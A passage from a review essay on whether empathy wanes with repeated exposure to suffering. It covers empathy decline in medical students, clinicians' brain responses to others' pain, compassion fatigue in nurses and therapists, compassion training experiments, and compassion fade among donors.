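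At the University of Navarra in Spain, Díez and colleagues found that students' Jefferson scores rose by about 7 points over six years. In the last three of those years, the school ran workshops on empathy and professionalism, and students wrote about moments on the wards when they had seen compassion or noticed its absence. But scores had already risen by about 2 points during the third year, when students had their first clinical placement, before any workshops. Only 61 of the 169 students who joined the study completed the Jefferson scale all four times, so the result may overrepresent the more committed students.

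An average can also stay level while individuals change. In *Empathy and Its Predictive Factors in Undergraduate Health Professional Students*, empathy scores showed no overall change, but nearly half of the students' scores rose and nearly half fell. Some of this is probably noise, because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice. Researchers would need at least a third measurement to tell whether the scores that fell kept falling.

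### Sharing feelings and understanding them

Several studies suggest that students' understanding of other people can hold steady or improve while their emotional response declines or stays about the same. Carrard and colleagues cite a British study in which cognitive empathy remained stable while affective empathy declined, though the decline was significant only among men. Andersen and colleagues describe an Ethiopian study in which final-year students had more cognitive empathy than first-year students but about the same emotional empathy. In Lausanne, students' ability to recognize emotions kept improving for two years after their self-reported sharing of others' emotions had levelled off.

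Total scores can hide such differences. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index covers both concern for others and one's own distress, so the total at Fudan could have stayed level if concern rose and distress fell. In Navarra, Díez and colleagues reported the two separately, and found that empathic concern rose by 1.4 points over the course while personal distress did not change significantly. If the students had been habituating to suffering in general, their distress should have fallen. The lack of a significant change is only weak evidence against habituation, because the questionnaire asks about life in general, and a student may grow used to blood on the ward but still panic when a friend is hurt.

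### Brain activity in practitioners

Attitude questionnaires are a poor measure of a doctor's immediate response to another person's pain. *Expertise Modulates the Perception of Pain in Others* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2007) compared brain scans of physicians who practised acupuncture with those of a matched control group. Both groups watched short videos of needles going into people's mouths, hands and feet, and of cotton swabs touching the same places.

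In the control group, the needles activated the front of the insula and of the cingulate cortex, along with areas that process touch and pain. The physicians showed no significant activation in these regions. Instead, they showed it in parts of the prefrontal cortex associated with regulating emotion, and in the temporoparietal junction, which is associated with understanding what others think and feel. According to HealthDay's *Brain 'Switch' Helps Doctors Deal With Patients' Pain*, the physicians rated the pain of the needles at about 3 out of 10, and the controls at about 7.

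Cheng and colleagues concluded that the physicians had learned to regulate their emotions. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers considered this control necessary for successful practice because it lets professionals manage the unpleasant feelings that other people's pain provokes. In a conference abstract with the same title, Chou, Cheng and colleagues argue that people who carry out painful procedures must have some way to keep their own distress from interfering with their work.

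The physicians' prefrontal activity is better evidence for regulation than for habituation, since a response that has faded should need no extra effort to control. But people use the prefrontal cortex for many other things, and the activity may instead reflect expertise, such as checking whether a needle is going into the right place.

Timing could help distinguish these explanations. Neumann and colleagues cite a later study of physicians' brains in which medical expertise reduced the response to others' pain at an early stage of processing, which researchers associate with automatic sharing of emotion. A deliberate effort to stay calm takes time, so it does not easily explain such an early difference. Regulation could become automatic after years of practice, but it would then look much like habituation. The Göttingen students' responses faded within 45 minutes without any medical training,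 so physicians' responses might also fade without special training.

Unfamiliar kinds of pain would make a better test. An acupuncturist who had only grown used to needles should respond fairly normally to seeing someone's hand caught in a car door. If she had learned a general way of controlling her feelings, her response to the trapped hand should also be weaker than other people's. Knowing that acupuncture needles hurt very little would leave that response intact, just as habituation would, so this test could confuse the two. Researchers could separate them by teaching other volunteers how little the needles hurt, without showing them hundreds of insertions.

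Self-selection is another possibility. People who are calm around needles may be more likely to take up acupuncture, and those who never get used to needles may leave. Comparing practitioners with other people at a single time can't rule this out. Researchers would have to scan students before their training and again several years later. Medicine as a whole does not seem to attract unusually unfeeling people, judging by their own reports. Andersen and colleagues list a Belgian study in which medical students scored higher than business students on every aspect of empathy, although medical students further into the course had lower scores. But choosing a needle-based specialty is a narrower decision and could still select for people who are calm around needles.

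The evidence that clinicians respond differently to pain is stronger than the evidence about why. Regulation is plausible and probably useful, but a weaker brain response alone does not show that it occurred.

### Do patients fare worse?

Students' ratings of themselves can move in the opposite direction from their behaviour. Andersen and colleagues describe an American study in which third-year students rated themselves as less empathic on the Jefferson scale than second-year students did, but scored higher for the empathy they showed in a practical clinical examination. Relatively few students took part in the examination, and some of the improvement may have come from learning what examiners want to see. Still, patients benefit when a doctor listens carefully and explains things kindly, even if the doctor first learned to do so for an examination.

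An earlier comparison by the Navarra group supports the same conclusion. Actors trained to play patients rated a graduating class that had taken the school's new programme as more empathic than the previous class, which had not. The two classes rated themselves about equally, so their self-ratings did not reflect the difference the actors saw.

These results broadly fit Butler's claim that people can become more ready to help as their feelings weaken, but they do not confirm it, because the Jefferson scale measures attitudes and nobody tracked the students' feelings during the examinations. They do suggest that a falling questionnaire score is a poor guide to how a student treats patients.

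The scale may still be informative about practicing doctors. Andersen and colleagues cite research in which diabetic patients whose physicians scored higher on it had better cholesterol and blood-sugar results. This partly answers Colliver's complaint that nobody had linked the questionnaires to patient care. But the research compared different doctors, so it does not show that a doctor's patients get worse as her score declines. Doctors who care more about patients' perspectives may also be more thorough in other ways.

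Andersen and colleagues also cite a finding that patients who rated their physician as highly empathic were 20 times as likely to report a better result from treatment. This finding is more dramatic but less informative, because the patients judged both the physician and the result. Those who recovered well may have remembered their doctors more warmly.

Pain estimates could affect treatment more directly, because a doctor who thinks a procedure hurts little has less reason to offer pain relief. The gap between 3 and 7 in the acupuncture study is large enough to matter. Exposure alone might produce some of it, since non-clinicians in the experiments by Grégoire and colleagues also gave lower pain ratings after watching intense pain. But the physicians' lower ratings may have been accurate. Acupuncture needles are very thin, and people who insert them every day hear from patients how much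 they hurt, whereas the controls may have been imagining an injection.

To find out, researchers could ask both groups to estimate the pain of patients who had already rated it themselves. If the patients' own ratings were close to 3, experience would have made the physicians more accurate. If they were close to 7, the physicians might well give too little pain relief, even if they cared about their patients as much as ever.

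## Compassion fatigue in nurses, therapists and aid workers

Nurses who feel that their work has worn out their ability to care often call this compassion fatigue. The term covers two nearly opposite problems, feeling too little for patients and feeling too much. Lee (2026), in *Compassion Fatigue*, a briefing for the Emergency Nurses Association in the United States, traces the term to a 1992 article by Joinson about nurses who had burned out and lost their ability to nurture. In 1995 the trauma researcher Charles Figley applied it to therapists who could not get their clients' traumas out of their minds.

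Figley's interest began with a Vietnam veteran called Doc, whom he interviewed in 1971. Doc had nursed marines during the war, and guilt about the patients he had not saved dominated his memories. Figley later argued that helpers can develop something very like post-traumatic stress disorder from other people's traumas. They relive the events, avoid reminders of them and stay tense. Researchers call this secondary traumatic stress. Figley described compassion fatigue as "a more user friendly term" for it in an introduction to *Compassion Fatigue* on his institute's website.

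### Figley's causal chain

Figley's *Compassion Fatigue* (2002), an article for psychotherapists, traces the condition to empathy. A therapist who notices her clients' pain and wants to relieve it tries to see the world as they do, and may come to feel some of their fear, hurt or anger. Some of this feeling stays with her after the session as a continuing pressure to relieve their suffering. Figley calls this pressure compassion stress.

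Compassion stress stays low if the therapist is satisfied with the help she has given and can put the client out of her mind between sessions. Otherwise it builds up. It is most likely to turn into compassion fatigue if she has gone a long time without a break, if the client's story brings back traumatic memories, or if illness or other upheaval disrupts her own life. The protective role of satisfaction fits Butler's view that people who can relieve suffering will fare differently from those who only watch it.

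In this model, a therapist without empathy would have little compassion stress and no compassion fatigue, so a therapist who had habituated to her clients' distress should be fairly safe. But Figley also writes that compassion fatigue reduces people's capacity for, or interest in, bearing the suffering of others. If so, the process should limit itself, because a therapist who empathizes less will take less stress home, but the model doesn't include this feedback.

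Sabo, in *Reflecting on the Concept of Compassion Fatigue*, criticizes Figley's model for running in only one direction and for treating compassion fatigue as something a person either has or lacks. She also objects that it does not explain how to halt the process, which is a little harsh, since satisfaction and disengagement both slow it down. Her more serious complaint is that Figley never makes clear what he means by empathy. Sharing a client's terror could plausibly wear a therapist out, but Sabo would expect understanding the client and conveying that understanding to make the work more fulfilling.

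Figley's main example looks more like motivated avoidance than exhaustion. Jane, a doctoral student with five years' experience as a counsellor, was treating a college student who felt guilty about leaving a dependent mother. Jane's supervisors noticed that she kept changing the subject in sessions. Jane felt guilty about her own chronically ill mother. General exhaustion should have affected her work with all her clients, but Figley describes trouble with one client and one painful subject.

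Part of Figley's treatment is to expose the therapist to whatever distresses her, often while she relaxes, until it distresses her less. He thinks exposure is the main reason such treatments work, although the right dose is hard to find. He therefore uses repeated exposure to others' suffering to treat compassion fatigue.

### Burnout and secondary traumatic stress

The usual definition of burnout combines emotional exhaustion, a reduced sense of accomplishment, and depersonalization, which means becoming cynical about patients and detached from them. Early researchers blamed the emotional demands of caring for people. According to Sabo, later researchers instead blamed mismatches between workers and their jobs, such as too much work, too little control or reward, unfair treatment, and values that conflict with the employer's. A nurse can burn out this way without seeing anything traumatic.

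| Condition | Usual cause | Onset | Signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnout | Overwork and other mismatches between worker and job | Gradual | Exhaustion, cynicism, a sense of achieving little |
| Secondary traumatic stress | Other people's traumatic experiences | Usually rapid, after a particular event | Fear, poor sleep, intrusive images, avoidance of reminders |
| Vicarious traumatization | Empathic work with traumatized people | Cumulative | A lasting change in the helper's basic beliefs |

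Experts disagree about how compassion fatigue relates to burnout and secondary traumatic stress. Figley equates it with secondary traumatic stress but also calls it a form of burnout. Lee writes that loss of empathy distinguishes it from burnout, although a nurse who has become detached and cynical through burnout has presumably lost some empathy too. The psychologist Beth Hudnall Stamm treats burnout and secondary traumatic stress as the two components of compassion fatigue. Her definition has been the most influential because researchers use her questionnaire more than any other.

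### What the questionnaire measures

*Professional Quality of Life Scale (ProQOL)* (Stamm, 2009) contains 30 statements. Respondents mark how often each has applied to them in the last 30 days, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). Ten statements concern compassion satisfaction, the pleasure of doing the work well. Ten concern burnout, such as feeling trapped by the job, and ten concern secondary traumatic stress, such as having intrusive, frightening thoughts because of the work. Each set gives a score from 10 to 50. Stamm counts 22 or less as low, 23 to 41 as moderate, and 42 or more as high.

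None of the statements is directly about caring less about patients. The closest is "I am a very caring person", which is one of the burnout statements. Agreeing with it lowers the burnout score.

A nurse who has stopped caring about her patients might still be happy, sleep well and never think about work at home. Her answer to the statement about caring would add 5 points to her burnout score instead of 1, but if her other nine answers were as favourable as possible, she would score 14, well within the low range. Her score for secondary traumatic stress could be 10, the minimum. A colleague who is constantly on edge and feels her patients' traumas as if they were her own could score 42 on the same scale and count as severely affected, even if she cares as much as she ever did.

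The score for secondary traumatic stress reflects how much patients' suffering still disturbs the nurse, so habituation should lower it. The scale can detect distress and exhaustion, but researchers need a different measure to find out whether compassion has faded. Lee treats loss of empathy as the mark of compassion fatigue but still suggests that hospitals consider screening staff with a version of the same scale.

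### How common is it?

Pooled estimates of compassion fatigue are high. Lv, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and risk factors of compassion fatigue in gynecological and obstetric nurses*, combined 15 studies of 6,799 nurses and found moderate to severe compassion fatigue in 77.6% of them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of compassion fatigue among healthcare professionals*, which covers Sub-Saharan Africa, gives a prevalence of 67% before the COVID-19 pandemic and 73% during it. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (42% to 91% before and 60% to 85% during), so the difference is not evidence that the pandemic made compassion fatigue more common.

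These percentages depend heavily on what counts as moderate. On Stamm's cut-offs, a nurse reaches the moderate range for secondary traumatic stress by answering "sometimes" to three statements and "rarely" to the other seven. Researchers also use different cut-offs. Garnett, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Compassion fatigue in healthcare providers*, reviewed studies from the pandemic, and three of those that used ProQOL had very similar averages but very different verdicts:

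| Country | Participants | Average score | Most common rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | 506 | 19.9 | High (60%) |
| Taiwan | 503 | 20.9 | Low (63%) |
| Greece | 105 | 22.3 | Moderate (51%) |

The Spanish staff had the lowest average score but the worst rating. Stamm's threshold for "high" is 42, almost three standard deviations (7.6 points each) above their average, so the Spanish researchers must have used a much lower threshold. The averages are more informative than the labels, and all three fall within Stamm's low range.

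Researchers also disagree about which part of the scale to report. *Associations Between Hospice Care Duties and Compassion Fatigue Among Nurses in Korea* uses only the secondary traumatic stress score, because ProQOL has no subscale called compassion fatigue. Other researchers follow Stamm and include burnout. ProQOL's *Professional Quality of Life Measure* page recommends looking at all three scores and warns that the scale is a screening and research tool that can't provide a diagnosis.

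Figures for disaster workers may also reflect direct trauma or burnout rather than compassion fatigue. Figley cites a study in which 60.5% of mental health workers who helped after the Northridge earthquake in California met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Some of them had probably been through the earthquake themselves, which would make their trauma direct. He also cites a study of counsellors in Oklahoma City, where a single self-test put 73.5% at moderate or greater risk of compassion fatigue and 76.5% at moderate or greater risk of burnout. The similar percentages may mean that the counsellors had both, or that the test did not separate them well. Other researchers analysed a compassion fatigue scale in social workers and found that it mixed secondary trauma with job burnout.

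### Do more years and more cases make it worse?

A review of 90 studies of healthcare workers lists fewer years of experience among the reported risk factors for compassion fatigue. If exposure steadily used up compassion, we would expect the most experienced staff to score highest. Experienced nurses may have habituated or become better at the job, or the nurses who suffered most may have left.

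The African meta-analysis seems to show the opposite, finding compassion fatigue in 87% of nurses and 50% of nursing students. But only two studies covered students, and qualified nurses differ from students in their hours and responsibilities as well as in the number of deaths they have seen.

Evidence on how caseloads affect compassion fatigue is limited. Figley describes a 1995 survey of 132 marriage and family therapists. On average, 63% of their clients were traumatized, but the therapists as a group had only moderate compassion fatigue. Those who were unhappier with their caseloads tended to report more of it (r = .20), but this relationship accounted for just 4% of the variation in compassion fatigue. Unhappiness with a caseload is also a poor measure of how much suffering it contains.

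Studies that follow the same people over time are more useful. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* reports on 131 people who review online material, some of it violent or abusive, and who were assessed three times. Their secondary traumatic stress did not change significantly. From the first assessment to the last, burnout rose by 1.2 points on average and compassion satisfaction fell by 1.6. These changes are small, but they look more like the effects of a draining job than of accumulating trauma. All the moderators were in a resilience programme, which may have protected them. The first two rounds included 311 moderators, so the worst affected may have dropped out before the third.

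In *Building resilience in animal research*, 53 people who worked with laboratory animals showed no major change in their ProQOL scores over two years, while their employers were running support programmes. Most said they had experienced compassion fatigue in the past, but most did not feel they had it at the time of either survey. For many of them it seems to have been temporary, which would not count as drift.

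*Psychosocial Impact of COVID-19 on Intensive Care Unit Personnel* found high compassion satisfaction among 81% of respondents at the start of the study, 78% at the first peak of the pandemic, and 83% three months and 74% six months after that peak. But the number of respondents fell from 205 to 61 over the same period, and the response rate from 33% to 10%, so the dip at the end could easily come from a change in who answered.

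A better test of whether the amount of exposure matters would record how many deaths or traumatic cases nurses saw and how many hours they worked. Researchers could then check whether nurses who saw more deaths in a year changed more than colleagues who worked the same hours.

### Is compassion to blame?

Sceptics accept that many nurses are distressed and exhausted but doubt that compassion is the cause. The review of 90 studies found no research showing that exceptionally compassionate carers are more susceptible to compassion fatigue. It also found that most studies relied on ProQOL, which does not measure any element of compassion. The review describes the term "compassion fatigue" as a euphemism for work-related stress. Ledoux's *Understanding compassion fatigue* (2015) found that the nursing literature contains many conflicting definitions and conflicting advice about what to do. Ledoux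 concluded that none of the definitions matches what researchers in other fields mean by compassion.

Workload is an alternative explanation. A ward with many dying patients may also have more emergencies, longer shifts and fewer chances to rest. Lee cites studies that link compassion fatigue to stressful workloads, poor working conditions and a lack of support. Managers who blame a nurse's exhaustion on her compassion may send her on a mindfulness course when the ward needs another nurse.

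Some evidence suggests that devotion carries a risk. Sabo describes a survey of 216 hospice nurses in which self-sacrificing behaviour was the main factor among the 170 at moderate or high risk of compassion fatigue. But these nurses also reported more demands in their lives, more post-traumatic stress and less emotional support at work, so the survey can't isolate the effect of caring. Nurses can also be deeply compassionate without caring more for their patients than for themselves.

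Sceptics have a stronger case against the term "compassion fatigue" than against all the problems it covers. Overwork explains why a nurse is tired and cynical, but it does not explain well why she has frightening images of one particular patient. Secondary traumatic stress therefore seems worth treating as a separate problem, even if compassion does not cause it.

### Training people in empathy and compassion

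Singer and her colleague Olga Klimecki attribute compassion fatigue to empathic distress. *Contesting the term ‘compassion fatigue’* (Hofmeyer, Kennedy and Taylor, 2020) applies Singer and Klimecki's argument to nurses. When a nurse shares a patient's pain and loses track of whose pain it is, she becomes overwhelmed and wants to get away. Singer and Klimecki therefore suggest calling the condition "empathic distress fatigue" and recommend compassion training as a treatment.

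Much of the support for this view comes from two training experiments. *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training* (Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues, 2013) compared 28 women who learned a compassion meditation with 30 who learned a memory technique. Both groups took a six-hour course, followed by evening classes and practice at home. The meditators pictured someone they loved, then tried to extend the same warmth to themselves, a neutral person, someone in difficulty and finally strangers.

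Before and after training, the women lay in a scanner and watched silent clips from news footage and documentaries. Half the clips showed people in distress and half everyday activities. After each clip, the women rated their empathy, positive feeling and negative feeling from 0 to 10. Before training, the distressing clips produced more negative feeling than the everyday ones, and higher empathy ratings went with more activity in the front of the insula and the midcingulate cortex. Compassion training increased positive feeling, even during the distressing clips. The meditators also showed more activity than the memory group in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the ventral tegmental area and other regions that researchers associate with reward and affection.

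In the second experiment, participants trained first in empathy and then in compassion. According to *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*, 25 women took both courses, and 28 took two memory courses instead. *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014) reports that the two kinds of training had different effects on both the brain and feelings.

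| Stage | Feelings during the clips | Regions where activity increased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After empathy training | More empathy and more negative feeling | Front of the insula, front of the midcingulate cortex |
| After compassion training as well | More positive feeling; the rise in negative feeling reversed | Medial orbitofrontal cortex, ventral striatum, part of the front of the cingulate cortex |

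This is good evidence that people can respond to suffering in more than one way, and that a short course can change how they respond. The memory group watched clips on the same schedule, so repeated scanning alone does not explain the difference. But all the women who learned compassion had learned empathy first, and some of their negative feeling might have subsided anyway once they stopped practising empathy. A group that stopped after the first course would have tested this, and a group that took the courses in reverse order would have shown whether compassion can prevent distress as well as relieve it.

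The participants may also have known what the researchers hoped to find. In the 2013 experiment, Klimecki and colleagues encouraged them to use their new skills while watching the final clips. A woman who has just spent a day cultivating warmth may report warm feelings partly because she thinks she should. Klimecki's memory training was enjoyable and demanding, but nobody would expect it to make them kinder. In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) guarded against the effect of such expectations by giving one group a placebo described as a hormone that increases compassion.

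The amount people practised did not correlate with any of the results in either experiment. We might expect a correlation if practice caused the changes, but home practice is hard to measure accurately. In a later randomized trial, *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, people trained with an app. Their compassion for others rose by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, whether they practised mindfulness alone or talked through their feelings with a partner. Training can apparently increase compassion modestly, and no single method seems necessary.

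We can't learn much about fatigue from these experiments. Klimecki's participants were healthy young women, and the clips lasted 10 to 18 seconds. The researchers used a new set of clips at each visit to prevent habituation. That was sensible for measuring the effect of training, but because of it the experiments cannot show whether compassion fades less with repetition than empathic distress does. Hofmeyer and colleagues go too far when they write that neuroscientists have confirmed that compassion does not cause fatigue. To test that claim, researchers would need to train some nurses in compassion and others in something equally appealing, then follow both groups on busy wards for a year or more.

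### Empathy as effort

Another possibility is that people avoid empathy because it is hard work. Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019), in *Empathy Is Hard Work*, tested this by having people choose repeatedly between two decks of cards showing photographs of other people. They had to try to feel what the person felt if they drew from one deck, but only describe the person's appearance if they drew from the other. In 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck about 35% of the time. They also rated empathizing as more effortful and more unpleasant than describing, and thought they were worse at it.

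Nobody in these studies had to give money or help anyone, so participants must have been avoiding the empathizing itself. When the researchers led participants to believe they were good at empathizing, the preference for the other deck disappeared. This fits the role of satisfaction in Figley's model, since a therapist who believes her efforts work has less reason to hold back.

People who had never worked with patients showed this kind of avoidance within a short experiment, so it does not require years of exposure. In *Empathy Choice in Physicians and Non-Physicians*, Cameron and Inzlicht (2020) gave a similar task to doctors and to non-doctors of similar backgrounds. The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they avoided empathy. If years of seeing patients suffer made empathy steadily more effortful, the doctors should have avoided it more often.

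Compassion may take effort too. In *Caring Is Costly*, Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht (2022) found that people tended to avoid feeling compassion when they had the choice, and rated it more mentally taxing than empathy. They avoided it less when the other person was someone close to them. This counts against the idea that compassion is a pleasant and almost inexhaustible alternative to empathy. But the participants had no training in compassion, and Klimecki's meditators might have found it easier. Declining to feel compassion for a photograph is also very different from neglecting a patient.

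### Do empathic people burn out less?

Figley's model suggests that the most empathic helpers should be the most vulnerable to compassion fatigue. A 2024 meta-analysis found a weak relationship in the opposite direction, though it examined burnout rather than compassion fatigue. Across 21 studies of 27,129 medical students, those with higher empathy scores tended to have lower burnout scores (r = −.15), and empathy accounted for about 2% of the differences in burnout.

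| | Emotional exhaustion | Depersonalization | Personal accomplishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive empathy | −.10 | −.15 | .21 |
| Affective empathy | No significant link | No significant link | No significant link |

The strongest link was between cognitive empathy, or understanding patients' perspectives, and a greater sense of accomplishment. Students who understand their patients may treat them more successfully and feel more competent as a result. An earlier meta-analysis of doctors and nurses found the same link. In that analysis, staff with more empathic concern were less detached from patients, but no less exhausted.

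Among the medical students, exhaustion neither rose with affective empathy, as it should have if sharing patients' pain wore people out, nor fell with concern for others, as it should have if compassion protected them. However, the meta-analysis is a poor test of Singer and Klimecki's distinction because most of its studies measured affective empathy with questions about concern for others, some used questions about sharing feelings, and it grouped the two together.

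Nineteen of the 21 studies surveyed students only once, so even a strong correlation between empathy and burnout would not show which came first. Empathy might protect students from burnout, but burned-out students may also have too little energy to imagine a patient's point of view. A supportive medical school could also raise empathy and reduce burnout. Students rated their own empathy and burnout, so a student in a good mood might give flattering answers to both questionnaires.

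Researchers could learn more by measuring burnout and empathy several times. If burnout reduces empathy, then among students who start with equal empathy, those who are more burned out should lose more of it over the following year. If empathy protects against burnout, then among students who start equally burned out, the more empathic ones should burn out less. Both could be true, and a small loss of empathy might then grow, because a student who understands her patients less would find the work less rewarding, burn out further and understand them less still.

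## Donors facing many victims and long crises

Unlike nurses, whose work exposes them to suffering, donors can usually avoid it. People often claim that donors feel less for many victims than for one, and that they lose interest when a crisis drags on. The first claim describes compassion fade, although some researchers also use the term for the second.

Only the claim about long crises concerns repeated exposure. Someone who reads one appeal for eight children and gives little has not had time to get used to such appeals. Similarly, a nurse having eight patients tonight is different from her being in her eighth year on the ward. Most experiments on the number of victims show each person a single appeal, so they can't test whether donors habituate. Researchers would have to follow the same donors, or at least the same fund, through a long crisis.

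### How feeling responds to numbers

Suppose that a story about one starving child produces 10 units of concern in a reader. Her concern for larger groups could follow any of these invented patterns:

| Children | Proportional | Levelling off | Fading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 9 |
| 8 | 80 | 28 | 6 |

In the "levelling off" column, concern grows with the square root of the number of children. The reader feels nearly three times as much concern for eight children as for one, but only about a third as much for each child. Only the last column shows compassion fade in the strict sense. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, point out that psychologists have used a similar term, the collapse of compassion, for both a fall in compassion and a failure to rise. If donors' concern levels off, a charity loses nothing by mentioning all eight children,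 but if their concern fades, it would raise more by leaving out seven.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that both patterns arise because people decide whether to help mainly from a quick emotional reaction, which responds to vividness, novelty and closeness but hardly at all to quantity. A report of 300,000 deaths may move a reader no more than a report of 200,000 would, because she can't picture that many people the way she can picture one child with a name and a face.

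In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) found that the decline may begin with the second victim. In one comparison, people gave most when they read about a girl called Rokia, and less when they read about Rokia and a boy called Moussa. ERNOP (2025), a European research network on philanthropy, says that several limits might weaken emotion, including people's difficulty in identifying more than four elements at once. That difficulty could explain why feeling stops growing, but not why it would fall between one child and two. Västfjäll and colleagues also reversed the decline by describing several victims in a more unified way. Helping a unified group presumably costs as much as helping the same children separately, so this result suggests that it matters how easily people can picture the victims.

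Brain imaging offers some support for a limit of this kind. Ye, Heldmann and colleagues (2020), in *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, played 20 short news stories to 21 people in a scanner. The stories were disturbing or neutral, and each was about either one person or many. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in taking another's perspective, responded more strongly to stories about one person. Nobody asked the listeners for help, so they had little reason to hold back their response. But a story about "thousands" of people offers no particular person whose perspective a listener could take, which may be enough to explain the weaker activity. Activity in the right anterior insula, which researchers associate with sharing feelings, depended on whether the story was disturbing, not on how many people it was about. The experiment is therefore better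 evidence for a limit on perspective-taking than for a limit on feeling.

### Holding back to avoid the cost

Cameron and Payne propose that people could feel a great deal for large groups but avoid doing so because they expect the feeling to be overwhelming or the help to be expensive. Cameron's later card experiments found that people avoid empathy even when no money is at stake, but the expense of helping is central to this earlier proposal. Cameron and Payne cite previous work in which people who expected helping to demand a large commitment chose to hear a less emotional appeal. Of the 22 studies they found that reported a collapse of compassion, 15 had asked participants for a donation.

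They first checked that people expect helping a larger group to cost more. They gave 61 students a description of the war in Darfur, in western Sudan, along with the photographs, names and ages of either one child or eight. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the cost of helping at 3.3 for one child and 4.5 for eight.

Experiment 1 used the same materials with 120 students. Cameron and Payne told all of them that they would later rate their feelings towards the child or children, and told half that they would also say how much they would be willing to donate. The students then looked at the materials for a minute and answered nine questions about compassion.

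The effect of the number of children on compassion depended on whether students expected a request for money (interaction p = .03). When they expected no request, they felt more compassion for eight children than for one. When they expected a request, they felt slightly more for one child than for eight, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .28). Expecting a request lowered compassion for the eight children (p = .01) but not for the single child. Experiment 1 suggests that people feel less for a group when they expect to be asked for money, but it did not reliably produce compassion fade.

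In Experiment 2, Cameron and Payne asked whether care fades more in people who are good at controlling their emotions. Sixty students, all expecting a donation request, moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt about one, four or eight children. Students who reported little difficulty managing their emotions felt less upset about larger groups, but the number of children made no reliable difference among those who reported more difficulty.

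The slider also recorded when the difference appeared. If students had been overwhelmed and then calmed themselves, their upset about eight children should have risen and then dropped. Instead, it stayed fairly low from the start, while upset about one child climbed. Cameron and Payne conclude that skilled students prevented the feeling from developing. The timing alone would also fit Slovic's account, in which a group never triggers the feeling. Cameron and Payne's stronger evidence is that the pattern depended on the students' skill.

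Experiment 3 tested whether controlling emotion can cause the fading. Cameron and Payne told some of 112 students to stay detached and others to let themselves feel whatever came. In the second half of the minute, students told to stay detached were more upset about one child than about eight, while the others showed no reliable difference. However, the two groups did not differ reliably in how upset they were about the eight children (p = .32). The experiment is also stronger evidence that detachment can produce fading than that donors detach themselves spontaneously.

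The slider measured how upset students felt, which is closer to empathic distress than to compassion. A student who keeps herself from becoming upset about eight children might still want to help them. Experiments 2 and 3 did not test whether she would give less.

### A larger test of Experiment 1

In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022) repeated Cameron and Payne's Experiment 1 online with 1,177 Americans. The team included Slovic and Västfjäll, who favour the rival explanation. This time people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a donation request. The interaction found in the original experiment was absent for compassion (p = .913) and for how much of an imaginary $25 people said they would donate.

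The result is a problem for both explanations. Cameron and Payne would expect compassion for the eight children to drop when people expected a request. Slovic's account allows feeling to level off, but it does not readily explain why the same materials produced fading in one experiment and an increase in another. The increase was small and not proportional to the number of children, which accounted for about 2% of the variation in compassion.

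Hagman and colleagues also checked whether the instructions had worked. Of the people told they would be asked about a donation, 67% said they had expected such a question. Of those not told, 59% had expected one anyway, probably because pictures of children in a war zone look like a charity advertisement. The groups therefore differed by only about eight percentage points in the expectation the instructions were meant to create.

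This makes the replication a weak test of the theory. Suppose expecting a request lowers compassion for eight children by one point. If the instructions change what only 8% of participants expect, the average falls by 0.08 points, which even a large study could miss. But the same problem makes the original result harder to believe. If most of the students in Experiment 1 also expected a request whatever they read, the instructions should have had little effect on them too.

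Hagman and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing people who said they had expected a request with people who said they had not. Those who had expected one reported slightly more compassion, and they too felt more for eight children than for one. This comparison is less reliable than it looks because the researchers did not assign people to expect a request. Someone moved by the pictures may start thinking about donating and then assume a request will follow.

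The replication repeated only Experiment 1. Hagman and colleagues included a short version of the questionnaire on managing emotions, and scores on it did not change the effect of the number of children. They did not track feelings second by second or instruct anyone to stay detached, so the replication does not contradict the results of Experiments 2 and 3, though those results come from 60 and 112 students at one university.

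### Do people really give less to groups?

*Helping one or helping many* (Butts and colleagues, 2019), the largest summary of the research, combined 41 studies with a total of 13,259 participants. Its results suggest that people become less willing to help, and give less help, as the number of victims rises.

However, empathic concern did not fall significantly. When groups were larger, people instead expected to feel less good after helping and thought their help would make less difference. A donor who gives $5 towards one child's meals may feel that she has achieved something, while the same $5 for a million children may seem pointless. She could be equally concerned in both cases. If so, compassion fade is a poor name for what happens, and Slovic's account and Cameron and Payne's both overstate the role of weakened concern. Butts and colleagues did find signs, though, that expected good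 feeling and perceived impact influence concern.

Journals may have been more likely to publish experiments that found compassion fade than ones that did not, which could bias a meta-analysis. Large replications have therefore become important, especially for a related finding called the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to a specific person with a name or a face than to anonymous or statistical victims. Many experiments have compared one named child with statistics about millions. This changes both identity and number, so the results don't show which made the difference.

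In a well-known paper, *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave more to an identifiable victim than to statistical ones. People who were taught about this inconsistency gave less to the identifiable victim but no more to the others, so total giving fell. FORRT's entry on the paper in an atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and records it as a failure. Maier and colleagues found no identifiable victim effect, and their margin of error left room for one that explained at most 0.3% of the variation.

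*Compassion for all* (Meier, 2023) describes a 2005 experiment by two Israeli psychologists, Kogut and Ritov, in which people were more willing to pay for the treatment of one sick child with a name, age and picture than for an unidentified child or group. Another team repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans, who read about one or eight sick children who needed a $500,000 drug and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither the number of children nor the identifying details reliably changed giving, distress or sympathy. However, participants said they would give less to children with Russian names and nationality than to children presented as American.

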